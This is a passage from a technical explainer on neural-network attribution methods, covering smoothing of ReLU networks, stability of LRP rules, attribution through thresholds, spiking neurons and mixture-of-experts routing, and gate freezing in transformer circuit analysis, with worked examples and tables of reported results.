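Softplus smoothing also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. If we multiply the weights into unit a by 10 and the weights out of it by 0.1, a ReLU network still computes exactly the same function, so SmoothGrad gives both versions the same map. But if we replace the ReLU of a with softplus at β = 1, the maps differ. At (2.1, 1), the input to a is 0.1 in the original version and 1 in the rescaled one, so the softplus slopes are 0.52 and 0.73, and the scores for x2 are −0.05 and −0.46.

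With strong enough smoothing, both methods produce maps that no longer reflect the image. As β approaches zero, every softplus slope approaches a constant, so without max-pooling the map becomes the same for every image. Very strong input noise similarly obscures the image. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that at small β, gradient maps start to look like those of LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. Those maps depend little on the class, so I wouldn't count the resemblance in favour of a small β.

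### Stability at a ReLU kink

Some rules avoid jumps without smoothing. The table shows the scores in the example network as the input approaches (2, 1) from the side where *a*'s gate is closed and from the side where it is open.

| Rule | First output, closed → open | Second output, closed → open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, or basic LRP | (2, 1) → (4, −1) | (2, 1) → (0, 3) |
| z+ rule | (2, 1) → (2, 1) | (2, 1) → (2, 1) |
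| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 and the fallback | (2, 1) → (2, 1) | (2, 1) → (−2, 5) |
| Smoothed gradient times input | (3, 0) → (3, 0) | (1, 2) → (1, 2) |

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the size of these jumps. Under the basic rule, each input's score jumps by its contribution to the unit that switches, times the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. At (2, 1), x1 contributes 2 to a and x2 contributes −2. The gradient of the first output with respect to a is 1, so the jump is (2, −2). A tiny change in the input can cause a large jump if large contributions cancel at the unit.

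The z+ rule has no such jump, because its fractional gate shrinks to zero as the unit's activation does. The αβ rule usually behaves the same way, except when a unit makes the only negative contribution to the unit above it, as unit a does for the second output. The rule then assigns that unit a fixed share of the relevance, however small its activation is.

The z+ map doesn't jump here because the rule ignores what changed, but it is wrong on the open side. It gives x2 a positive score there, even though raising x2 lowers the first output. The smoothed map doesn't jump either, but it gives x2 a score of zero on both sides, although the true slopes are 1 and −1.

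Gibaru and Nyiri's noise test on VGG-16 shows the same contrast in a full-size network. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the explained logit by a median of only 5 × 10⁻⁶ on 40 photographs, but it switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU gates and changed the winner in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The basic LRP map changed by 1.5 percent, while the maps from the z+ rule, the αβ rule and a version that sets α and β separately at each unit changed by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. These numbers fit the theory, although it describes one switch at a time and the noise caused thousands at once.

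The stable maps hardly depended on the class. Their pixel rankings for the top two classes had a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 under the basic rule. But they were much better at predicting which patches of the image would hurt the classification when blurred, scoring 0.42 to 0.43, compared with 0.05 for the basic rule and about 0 for random maps. Because the stable maps failed the first test and did well on the second, measuring stability can't replace either test.

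*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* presents a recent variant of Integrated Gradients that splits the path from the baseline into steps and divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. A pixel with gradient g gets a share proportional to exp(g²/τ), where τ is a temperature setting. The paper bounds how much a small change in the image can change the map, and the part of this bound that comes from changes in the shares falls as 1/(2τ).

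But as τ grows, the shares become more equal, and in the limit every pixel gets the same score, as under one of the silly rules from Montavon and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that a large τ makes features harder to tell apart in the map, and it picks τ = 3 by experiment. It reports stability about 47 times better than the next-best method on average, but its fidelity scores only roughly match the best of the others.

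The bound also assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved. ReLU networks break this assumption. In the example network, the gradient changes by √5 between two points on opposite sides of the border, however close they are. If they are 0.0001 apart, the constant would have to exceed 22,000, and closer points would need a larger one. The paper treats ReLU networks in an appendix. Blurring a ReLU network would make its gradient Lipschitz, but the theorem would then apply to the blurred network rather than the original.

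### Measuring the gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a way to measure what smoothing costs. They think of a smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate, f̃, and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The surrogate is unknown for most methods, so the gap is approximated using Fourier analysis, as the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient. A map's expected frequency is the average of its frequencies, weighted by their strength, and is high for grainy maps.

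The table gives the results in the paper's units, averaged over 1,000 images. The first two columns are for small convolutional networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, one with ReLU and one with softplus. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer.

| Method | ReLU network: frequency (gap) | Softplus network: frequency (gap) | ResNet50: gap | Vision transformer: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
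| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.019 | undefined |

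SmoothGrad has the largest gap on the ReLU network, as we would expect of a method designed to remove fine detail. This confirms that its blur is substantial at the usual widths.

A small gap is harder to interpret, because the measure can show that two maps differ but not that they agree. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure ignores shifts and rotations, but moving a map from the dog to the sofa would therefore leave the gap at zero. Integrated Gradients has a small gap even though it measures something different from the gradient.

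The zeros for guided backpropagation probably come from the software. Mehrpanah and colleagues used Captum for the pretrained networks, and Captum doesn't modify GELU, the activation in the vision transformer, so it most likely returned the plain gradient. The softplus network may have the same problem.

The most attractive option in the table is training with softplus from the start, which cut the expected frequency of the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. There is no surrogate, and therefore no gap, because the smooth function makes the predictions. ReLU networks usually trained faster, and Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair. Training with softplus doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

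### Reporting the width

Anyone presenting a smoothed map should state the smoothing width, just as they should state the baseline for an Integrated Gradients map. For SmoothGrad, they should give σ, the pixel scale, the number of noisy copies, and whether the software took absolute values before averaging. For softplus, they should give β and the layers where it replaced ReLU.

Smoothing settings can vary even within one paper. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 50 copies with 10 percent noise for its pictures, but 30 copies with 5 percent noise for its numerical test on a different dataset. It reports both settings, so readers can see that the test did not use the same smoothing as the pictures.

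The report should also give the output of the smoothed function next to the original output. For SmoothGrad this takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already processed the noisy copies and we only need to average their logits. If the average is far from the original logit, or the network assigns most copies to another class, the map explains a function that doesn't match the classifier on this image.

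Close agreement on the output doesn't guarantee a similar attribution map, as the 1.5 percent change at (2.1, 1) showed, so the map should also be shown at half and twice the chosen width, beside the plain gradient. The choice of width hardly matters for a region that keeps its sign and rough rank in all of these maps, but a claim about any other region has to state the width. Smilkov and colleagues found that the noise level that gives the best-looking map differs from image to image, which is a good reason to fix the width before looking at the maps.

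## How can a threshold or a hard routing choice be attributed?

Smoothing a ReLU network with a narrow blur changes its output only slightly, because the network is continuous. Other operations make the output jump. A spiking neuron emits 1 when its input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A JumpReLU unit, used in some sparse autoencoders, returns its input above a threshold and 0 below it. Sparse autoencoders approximate a language model's internal activations as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to the highest-scoring ones. The output can jump when a change in the ranking sends the token to a different expert.

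### Why a jump is worse than a kink

Suppose a JumpReLU unit has a threshold of 2 and its input z is 2.1. The output is 2.1 and the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that lowering z by 0.2 will give 1.9, but the actual output is 0. A ReLU's gradient is also wrong when the input crosses the kink, but only by the distance the input moves past it. The JumpReLU error doesn't shrink to zero with that distance, because even a move from 2.0001 to 1.9999 drops the output from 2.0001 to 0. A spiking neuron's slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the true gradient gives every input that feeds it a score of zero.

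Integrated Gradients is no longer complete either. On the path from a baseline of 0 to 2.1, the slope is 0 until z reaches 2 and then 1 for the last 0.1, so the attribution is 0.1 although the output rose by 2.1. No choice of slope at the threshold can fix this, because a single point adds nothing to the integral. The Rescale rule gives 2.1 because its secant slope uses the outputs at both ends, but its score still jumps from 0 to 2 as z crosses the threshold.

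SmoothGrad fails in a less obvious way. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the unit is on in 84 percent of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is 0.84. But the average output rises at a rate of 5.68. The missing 4.84 is the height of the jump (2) times the noise's probability density at the threshold (2.42). SmoothGrad therefore no longer gives the gradient of the blurred function, which we have to calculate from the outputs instead.

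### Filippov sets

Gibaru and Nyiri work through a mixture of two experts with a single input z. The router's scores are z and −z, so it sends positive inputs to the expert z + 1 and negative inputs to the expert 2z − 1. At z = 0 the scores tie, and the experts return 1 and −1.

The Clarke subdifferential, which collects nearby slopes at a kink, requires a function without jumps. Gibaru and Nyiri use a construction named after the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, which takes the (value, slope) pairs at points near the tie, finds their limits, and includes all weighted averages of those limits. In the example, the limits are (1, 1) from the right and (−1, 2) from the left. The Filippov set is the line segment between them, so values range from −1 to 1 and slopes from 1 to 2. At a ReLU kink, the same construction gives a single value, with slopes from 0 to 1.

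This is useful for attribution at a tie because it shows that the output, as well as the slope, is ambiguous, and by how much. Relevance then also becomes a set, containing one score for each consistent choice of experts and all the values between those scores.

However, the slopes in the set don't describe how the output changes when an input crosses the tie. Between z = −0.05 and z = 0.05 the output rises from −1.1 to 1.05, an average slope of 21.5, and that slope grows without limit as the two points get closer. Away from the tie, the set contains only the ordinary value and slope. At z = 0.1 it is the single pair (1.1, 1), which doesn't show that the output will drop by more than 2 if z falls by 0.2.

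The sets can also be too wide. Gibaru and Nyiri consider sign(x) − sign(x), computed by two separate units. The output is always 0, but combining the two units' sets at x = 0 gives every value from −2 to 2, because the calculation treats the units as independent even though they have the same input. They also state that their theory doesn't guarantee the resulting relevance is faithful.

### Invented slopes

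Training has the same problem, because gradient descent can't adjust a weight whose gradient is zero. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which keeps the threshold in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth curve, such as a sigmoid, in the backward pass. In networks whose units fire at random, researchers call this a straight-through estimator.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a straight-through estimator to train the thresholds of JumpReLU autoencoders. A small change in a threshold θ has no effect unless some pre-activation z is very close to θ, so the loss on a given example has zero slope with respect to θ almost everywhere. The paper therefore replaces the slope of the JumpReLU output with respect to θ by −θ/ε whenever z is within ε/2 of the threshold. With θ = 2 and ε = 0.2, this slope is −10 for z between 1.9 and 2.1.

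Averaged over all the training data, the loss changes smoothly with θ, because raising the threshold switches the feature off in a few more examples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues justify the number by proving that their rule estimates the slope of this average, using the examples near the threshold. But an attribution map explains one input, so there is no population of examples to average over. Their substitute is also a slope with respect to the threshold rather than z.

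For spiking neurons the averaging can come from noise in the neuron. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, compare an ordinary neuron with one that fires with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u − θ)))

where u is the neuron's input, θ is its threshold and β sets how sharply the probability rises. The expected output is p, and its slope is β·p·(1 − p). If the surrogate is the slope of the same sigmoid, it exactly equals the derivative of the noisy neuron's expected output.

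For instance, let β = 10 and u be 0.1 above the threshold. The noisy neuron fires with probability 0.73, and the surrogate slope is 1.97. Lowering u by 0.2 reduces the firing probability by 0.46, while the slope gives an estimate of 0.39. The same change takes the deterministic neuron's output from 1 to 0. So the surrogate describes the noisy neuron reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the deterministic neuron that the network uses.

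The match is no longer exact in networks with several layers. The derivative of the expected output isn't the product of the layers' expected derivatives, because later neurons depend on the spikes of earlier ones. Gygax and Zenke show that surrogate gradients match a "smoothed stochastic derivative", which is computed by sampling one pattern of spikes and averaging at each layer as if the previous layer's spikes were fixed. This takes little computation but is biased.

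Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, explain why the straight-through estimator is biased. A binary neuron's effect on the loss is the difference in loss between its two states, and the estimator replaces that difference with a linear approximation. The estimator is unbiased if, among other conditions, each neuron's firing probability is a linear combination of its inputs and the loss is linear in the outputs. Real networks break these conditions, and the errors compound with depth.

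The error can even reverse the sign of a derivative. Gygax and Zenke built a small network of steep sigmoids, so that a true gradient exists, and used flatter sigmoids in the backward pass. One unit feeds two hidden units with weights 0.05 and 0.1, and the output adds the first hidden unit and subtracts the second. The second hidden unit is nearly saturated and hardly responds, so the first dominates and the true derivative is positive. The flatter sigmoids make both units look responsive, so the second dominates because of its larger weight and the computed derivative is negative.

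They also integrated surrogate gradients around a closed loop in weight space. The integral would be zero if these were the true gradients of some other loss, but it stayed nonzero even with finer steps. So a surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, and the same is true of many altered ReLU rules in deeper networks.

Surrogates can still work for training, which only requires directions that usually reduce the loss, but an attribution map requires slopes that describe the network.

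### Attribution in spiking networks

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation in Spiking Neural Network Training* that surrogate slopes make Grad-CAM inaccurate in spiking networks. Grad-CAM weights each feature channel by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part, so inaccurate gradients give the channels the wrong weights.

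Their evidence is mainly a visual comparison of heatmaps, which doesn't isolate the surrogate as the cause. The error should also depend on the chosen layer. If only averaging and a linear classifier follow it, the gradient passes through no thresholds and needs no surrogate. Liu and colleagues replace Grad-CAM with a count of the spikes at each position, summed over channels and time steps. This suits their purpose of training a spiking network to imitate the heatmaps of a conventional one. But a spike count contains no information about the output, so it is the same for every class and can't explain why the network chose one.

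*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) measures the error in Integrated Gradients on small transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The models use spiking neurons and attention that either links two image patches or doesn't. With surrogate slopes, the sum of the pixel scores differed from the change in output by a median of 24 percent.

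They then developed thermal integration, a method that doesn't use gradients. It treats each binary unit like a particle with two states. At zero temperature the unit follows its threshold exactly, and at higher temperatures it sometimes ends up in the wrong state. In this picture, a surrogate slope is the unit's response at a temperature above zero, although the network runs at zero temperature.

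The method heats the units for every image patch until they fire at random, at the same average rate as in the normal network. It then cools the patches in stages. In each stage, it cools them one at a time in random order and credits each patch with the resulting change in the class logit, including any jump. The random numbers stay fixed throughout a run, so the credits sum exactly to the difference in the logit between the heated and normal networks.

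Sotero and colleagues compared ten methods on six tests that delete or insert patches, using 300 images for each of three trained networks. The table gives some of the results. A lower deletion score is better, and ranks run from 1 to 10.

| Method | Median completeness error | Deletion, black patches | Deletion, blurred patches | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 24% | 0.196 | 0.408 | 6.61 | 8.0 |
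| Shapley sampling, black patches | 0% | 0.121 | 0.390 | 4.39 | 7.0 |
| Shapley sampling, blurred patches | 0% | 0.208 | 0.204 | 3.28 | 6.7 |
| Thermal integration | 0% | 0.168 | 0.370 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| Random scores | – | 0.404 | 0.568 | – | – |

Shapley sampling ranked first whenever the test removed patches the same way the method did. Thermal integration ranked second or fourth on every test, so it is attractive when nobody knows which kind of removal is appropriate.

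The scores depend heavily on the starting state. When Sotero and colleagues heated only the attention links, with half of them on instead of the usual share, the scores were no better than random. Heating one patch at a time ranked the patches almost as well as the full method, but its scores missed the change in output by a median of 140 percent, so completeness mattered little for finding the important patches.

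Thermal integration needs 13,328 forward passes per image, and maps computed from separate halves of the samples had an average correlation of only 0.63. It measures a patch's effect only through the binary units, so it dropped to eighth place in a network that also had ordinary GELU layers. The spiking networks were small and classified only 64 percent of test images correctly.

### Holding the router's choice fixed

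Most mixture-of-experts layers multiply each chosen expert's output by a weight that depends smoothly on the router's scores. The gradient therefore reflects changes in these weights, but not changes in which experts the router chooses.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, write the total change along a path as

change in output = integral of the derivative + sum of the jumps

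In the two-expert example, the output rises from −3 at z = −1 to 2 at z = 1, a change of 5. Integrating the gradient gives 2 on the negative side and 1 on the positive side, and the jump adds the remaining 2. Integrated Gradients leaves out the jump, so it gives z a score of 3 however many steps it uses.

Fixing the choice at the expert z + 1, which the router picks at z = 1, changes the score to 2. This equals that expert's own change, from 0 to 2, so the attribution is complete, but only for a model that uses this expert everywhere. It leaves out the jump and the other expert's behavior where the router picks that one.

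*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested both versions on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. When the router chose experts again at each step of the path, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores differed from the change in output by a median of 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. With the experts fixed to those chosen for the real input, the median difference fell steadily from 37 percent at 50 steps to 17 percent at 200. Incomplete scores could still be useful, as their ranking of tokens beat random rankings on 91 percent of targets in a deletion test and 78 percent in an insertion test.

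The omitted choices can matter even for modest changes. Xu and colleagues swapped experts at up to three layers of two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, and predicted how the gap between two answers' scores would change. They based their predictions on first and second derivatives at five points along a path from the original experts to the replacements.

| Swaps at two or three layers, 24 questions | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
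|---|---|---|
| Swaps after which another layer chose different experts | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Mean prediction error, later choices free | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Mean prediction error, later choices fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average effect that remained with choices fixed | 91.2% | 92.8% |

The derivatives were nearly perfect for the model with fixed choices but much worse for the model as it really runs. Using twenty points instead of five barely helped, as the formula predicts. The errors were large because the jumps changed individual effects a lot, even though their average size stayed similar.

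Xu and colleagues reduced the error by estimating, from recorded router scores and expert outputs, which experts the later layers would choose. Across three sets of questions, the reduction was 60 to 63 percent on Qwen3.6 and 22 to 47 percent on Gemma4. The estimation currently takes more computation than making the swap and running the model, so running the model is better when there are only a few swaps to check.

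Sparse autoencoders pose a similar problem when they keep only the k features with the largest scores. Attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer affect features in the next, usually hold the original selection fixed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that switching off a single feature in small language models changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Features that entered or left the selection then accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change. With a ReLU autoencoder, which has kinks but no jumps, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent.

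Li's remedy adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects again. On one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, they were worse at predicting the change in its preference between verb forms, because the features that entered or left implied a bigger change than actually occurred. The jump occurs in the autoencoder, while the activations it describes change smoothly. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the jump is part of the model, so leaving it out changes what the map explains.

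Features near their thresholds need particular caution. In a public JumpReLU autoencoder, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found a drop rate of 61.8 percent for the features nearest their thresholds and 1.5 percent for those farthest away.

A map with fixed routing can't show why the router chose those experts, but a second map, of the margin between the router's scores, can. The choice jumps, while the margin is continuous and has a useful gradient. *RouterInterp* (2026) attributes such margins in the language model gpt-oss-20b to autoencoder features. In all five layers tested, features picked this way predicted the routing better than features picked by how much more active they were when the router chose the expert, or by how closely their directions matched the router's weights. In the two-expert example, the margin is z − (−z) = 2z. At z = 0.1 the margin is 0.2 and its slope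 is 2, so the choice will flip if z falls by 0.1, which the output's gradient of 1 does not show.

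## Why do attribution methods for language models freeze gates?

Holding a router's choice fixed is an example of freezing, which means treating some of the values a model computed for a prompt as constants and differentiating only the rest. Attribution methods for language models also freeze gates, attention weights and normalization scales.

Freezing a ReLU's gate doesn't change the gradient, because the gate equals the ReLU's derivative on each side of the kink. An ordinary gradient through a ReLU network is therefore already computed with frozen gates.

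### Gates that open gradually

GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Φ(z) works as a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1. The slope of GELU has two terms:

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the Gaussian bell curve at z. The first term treats the gate as a constant, and the second accounts for the gate opening further as z rises. Freezing keeps only the first.

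| z | GELU(z) | Frozen factor, GELU(z)/z | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 |

The derivative and the frozen factor have opposite signs for every z below about −0.75. For example, if z rises from −1 to −0.9, the output falls from −0.159 to −0.166, as the derivative predicts, while the frozen factor predicts a rise. If z instead rises from −1 to 0, the output rises by 0.159, exactly as the frozen factor predicts. The frozen factor is the secant slope between zero and z, so it correctly predicts the effect of removing the unit's input but can mispredict the effect of a small change.

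SiLU has the same form, with the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−z)) as its gate.

### The rules for a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each attention layer or MLP takes its input from a running sum called the residual stream, usually through a normalization layer, and adds its output back to the sum.

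We can write the frozen rules with a stop-gradient operator, sg, which leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass.

| Operation | Original | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | g(a) | a · sg(g(a)/a) |
| Product of two signals | p·q | ½·p·q + ½·sg(p·q) |
| Normalization by the root mean square r | xᵢ / r | xᵢ / sg(r) |
| Attention with weights Aₖ and values vₖ | Σ Aₖ·vₖ | Σ sg(Aₖ)·vₖ |

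Every frozen version gives the same output as the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use these rules on Llama 3.1 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

The activation rule is also called the identity rule because, in LRP terms, the unit passes its relevance on unchanged. The relevance above the unit is g(a) times the incoming signal, and the relevance below it is a times g(a)/a times the same signal, which is the same number.

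Normalization shows why plain Gradient×Input works badly in a transformer. Doubling every entry of a vector also doubles r, so the normalized vector stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The output therefore has zero slope in the direction of the input, and the Gradient×Input scores must sum to zero. For the vector (3, 1), r is √5, the first normalized entry is 1.342, and its Gradient×Input scores are (0.134, −0.134). With r frozen, the scores are (1.342, 0), which sum to the output. Setting the second entry to zero would raise the output slightly, to 1.414, but its frozen score of 0 does not reflect this effect.

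The rule for products, called the half rule, matters in gated MLPs, which most recent language models use. These compute two weighted sums of the same input, put one through SiLU, and multiply the results. We can build such a unit from the two weighted sums in the example network:

h = SiLU(x1 − 2·x2) · (x1 + x2)

At (3, 1), the first sum is 1 and the second is 4, so h is 0.731 × 4 = 2.92.

| Method at (3, 1) | Scores for x1 and x2 | Sum |
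|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | (13.33, −6.69) | 6.63 |
| SiLU gate frozen, no half rule | (10.97, −5.12) | 5.85 |
| SiLU gate frozen, with the half rule | (5.48, −2.56) | 2.92 |
| Fall in h when x1 alone, or x2 alone, is set to zero | (3.16, −5.65) | – |

Freezing the SiLU gate leaves a product of two linear functions. Doubling the input quadruples the product, and by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, multiplying each input by its gradient and summing the results gives exactly twice the product's value. Arora and colleagues use this to justify the half rule, because without it the total attribution would double at every gated MLP on a path. Shapley values also assign half of the product to each factor if absent factors are set to zero.

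Restoring the sum can make some scores better predictions of the effect of removing an input and others worse. In the table, the half rule comes closer to that effect for x1, but Gradient×Input comes closer for x2.

### From AttnLRP to replacement models

These rules reached language models through LRP. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer implementations by Ali and colleagues in 2022 used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the MLPs.

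AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the other parts of a transformer. It can run in one backward pass as Gradient×Input with altered local factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form for forecasting models because it is simple and efficient. Efficiency matters even more with long prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to study why language models fail on standard benchmarks, one of which had inputs averaging 12,374 tokens.

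*RelP* (2025), by Jafari and colleagues, moved the same idea from input tokens to components inside the model. It builds on activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. RelP keeps this formula but takes the gradient from an LRP-style backward pass.

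Implementations treat attention differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically describes groups of neurons, blocks all gradients through the queries and keys, the vectors that the model compares to set the attention weights. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies the half rule to attention as well, so half of the signal goes to the attention weights instead of all of it going to the values. Papers that report frozen-gate maps should therefore state which rule they used for attention.

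Attribution graphs also use freezing, but on a model with a changed forward pass. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to approximate them using more interpretable features. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators for one prompt. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, this makes all interactions between features linear. *Circuit Tracing* calls the result a local replacement model. RelP also has a replacement model in this sense, but it keeps the original MLPs, so its forward pass has no approximation error.

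### What the frozen pass differentiates

For a given prompt, the frozen pass computes the exact gradient of a modified version of the model. This version fixes every gate, attention weight and normalization scale at its value on that prompt. It also replaces each product p·q with ½·(q₀·p + p₀·q), where p₀ and q₀ are the values of p and q on that prompt. The modified model is linear in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), apart from a constant.

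This linear function has the same output as the model on that prompt but, unlike the model's tangent, usually has a different slope from the model. If the model has no bias terms, the function is zero when all the embeddings are zero, so the frozen scores are complete.

Unlike the true gradient, the frozen gradient omits how a change in an embedding opens or closes activation gates, shifts attention between tokens, and rescales every other entry through normalization. The half rule also halves the true slope through each factor of a product.

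Freezing the gates gives each prompt its own linear function, and the frozen maps for different prompts usually aren't gradients of any single function. A network with one hidden layer and ordinary activations is an exception. The frozen factor for SiLU is the sigmoid, which is the slope of softplus with β = 1, so freezing SiLU in such a network gives the exact gradient of the same network with softplus in its place. For GELU, the frozen factor Φ(z) is the average gate of a ReLU with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to its input. Freezing a smooth activation is therefore similar to smoothing a ReLU.

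Even a single gated unit has frozen factors that are not the slopes of one function. If the unit's two weighted sums are u and v, the frozen factor for u is ½·σ(u)·v and the factor for v is ½·u·σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid. At u = 1, the first changes with v at a rate of 0.37, and the second changes with u at a rate of 0.46. These rates would be equal if the factors were the slopes of one function.

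### How well do frozen gates predict interventions?

Testing the scores on the frozen model would be circular, because that model is linear and its gradient perfectly predicts its response to any change in the embeddings. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, with routers, derivatives were nearly exact as long as later choices stayed fixed. Intervening on the original model lets the gates, attention and normalization respond, so it measures the effects that freezing leaves out.

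Arora and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence in which the verb must agree with the subject. For each type, they scored the model's MLP neurons on 300 pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the scores on 40 new pairs. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average activations in the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference for the correct verb form, and removing them eliminated almost all of it.

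Integrated Gradients needed more neurons than RelP for the same result, even though it used ten backward passes instead of one. Ten steps is a coarse approximation, which may explain part of its disadvantage. RelP also did better in almost all the other settings, but not for sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

The advantage disappears for larger components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests, among other things, how well methods find the attention heads and MLP blocks responsible for a behaviour. On this test, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both their best version of RelP and the plain gradient, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for random selection. Freezing seems to help most when the scores have to distinguish between individual neurons.

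*RelP* compared its estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model must identify who receives something. Across eight models from four families, RelP matched those effects more closely than attribution patching did, mainly for the residual stream and the MLP outputs.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also studied subject–verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using a smaller model, pythia-1b. RelP and Integrated Gradients with eight steps shared 44 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons. This overlap is reassuring because Integrated Gradients used the original model's gradients, so freezing can't have changed the top of the ranking much. It doesn't prove that either method is accurate.

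Yao and colleagues blocked signals through later MLPs when scoring a neuron. Letting those signals through changed the top of the ranking less than the rest, keeping 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024.

They treated the scores as hypotheses and tested the neurons by intervention. In one test they set neurons to their average activations, and in another they swapped in activations from the sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. They reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings. They found the attention heads by intervention rather than with RelP, so the choice of heads didn't depend on frozen attention.

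Gibaru and Nyiri tested freezing on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier that uses GELU and layer normalization. They applied the basic LRP rule with the factor GELU(z)/z and held each normalization layer's standard deviation constant. The basic rule matches Gradient×Input on ReLU networks, but on ConvNeXt-Tiny the two methods' pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.12.

They compared the methods by region perturbation, which blurs patches of the image in order of their scores. Over 200 photographs, the frozen rule scored 0.216 and Gradient×Input scored 0.063. The difference is large, but they froze the GELU gates and the normalization together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. The best rule they tested, which divides relevance between positive and negative contributions according to how active each unit is, scored 0.249.

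A method trained on interventions can do better than hand-written backward rules. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of components by repeatedly replacing the lower-ranked ones with their activations from another prompt. The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, where the runner-up scored 1.95. In the paper's own comparison, it also beat every baseline tested, including AttnLRP. However, its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures. It also needs many training steps, while AttnLRP needs one backward pass, so frozen gates are still useful for a quick first ranking.

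### Where freezing misleads

When attention weights are frozen, tokens get no credit for their effect on those weights. Suppose an attention head reads from two tokens with values 1 and −1 and weights 0.88 and 0.12, so its output is 0.76. A third token supplies the query, and changing it would swap the two weights and make the output −0.76. The query token controls the sign of the output, but it gets a score of zero through this head, and the two tokens being read get all the credit. Applying the half rule to attention avoids this automatic zero because some of the signal can then reach the queries and keys.

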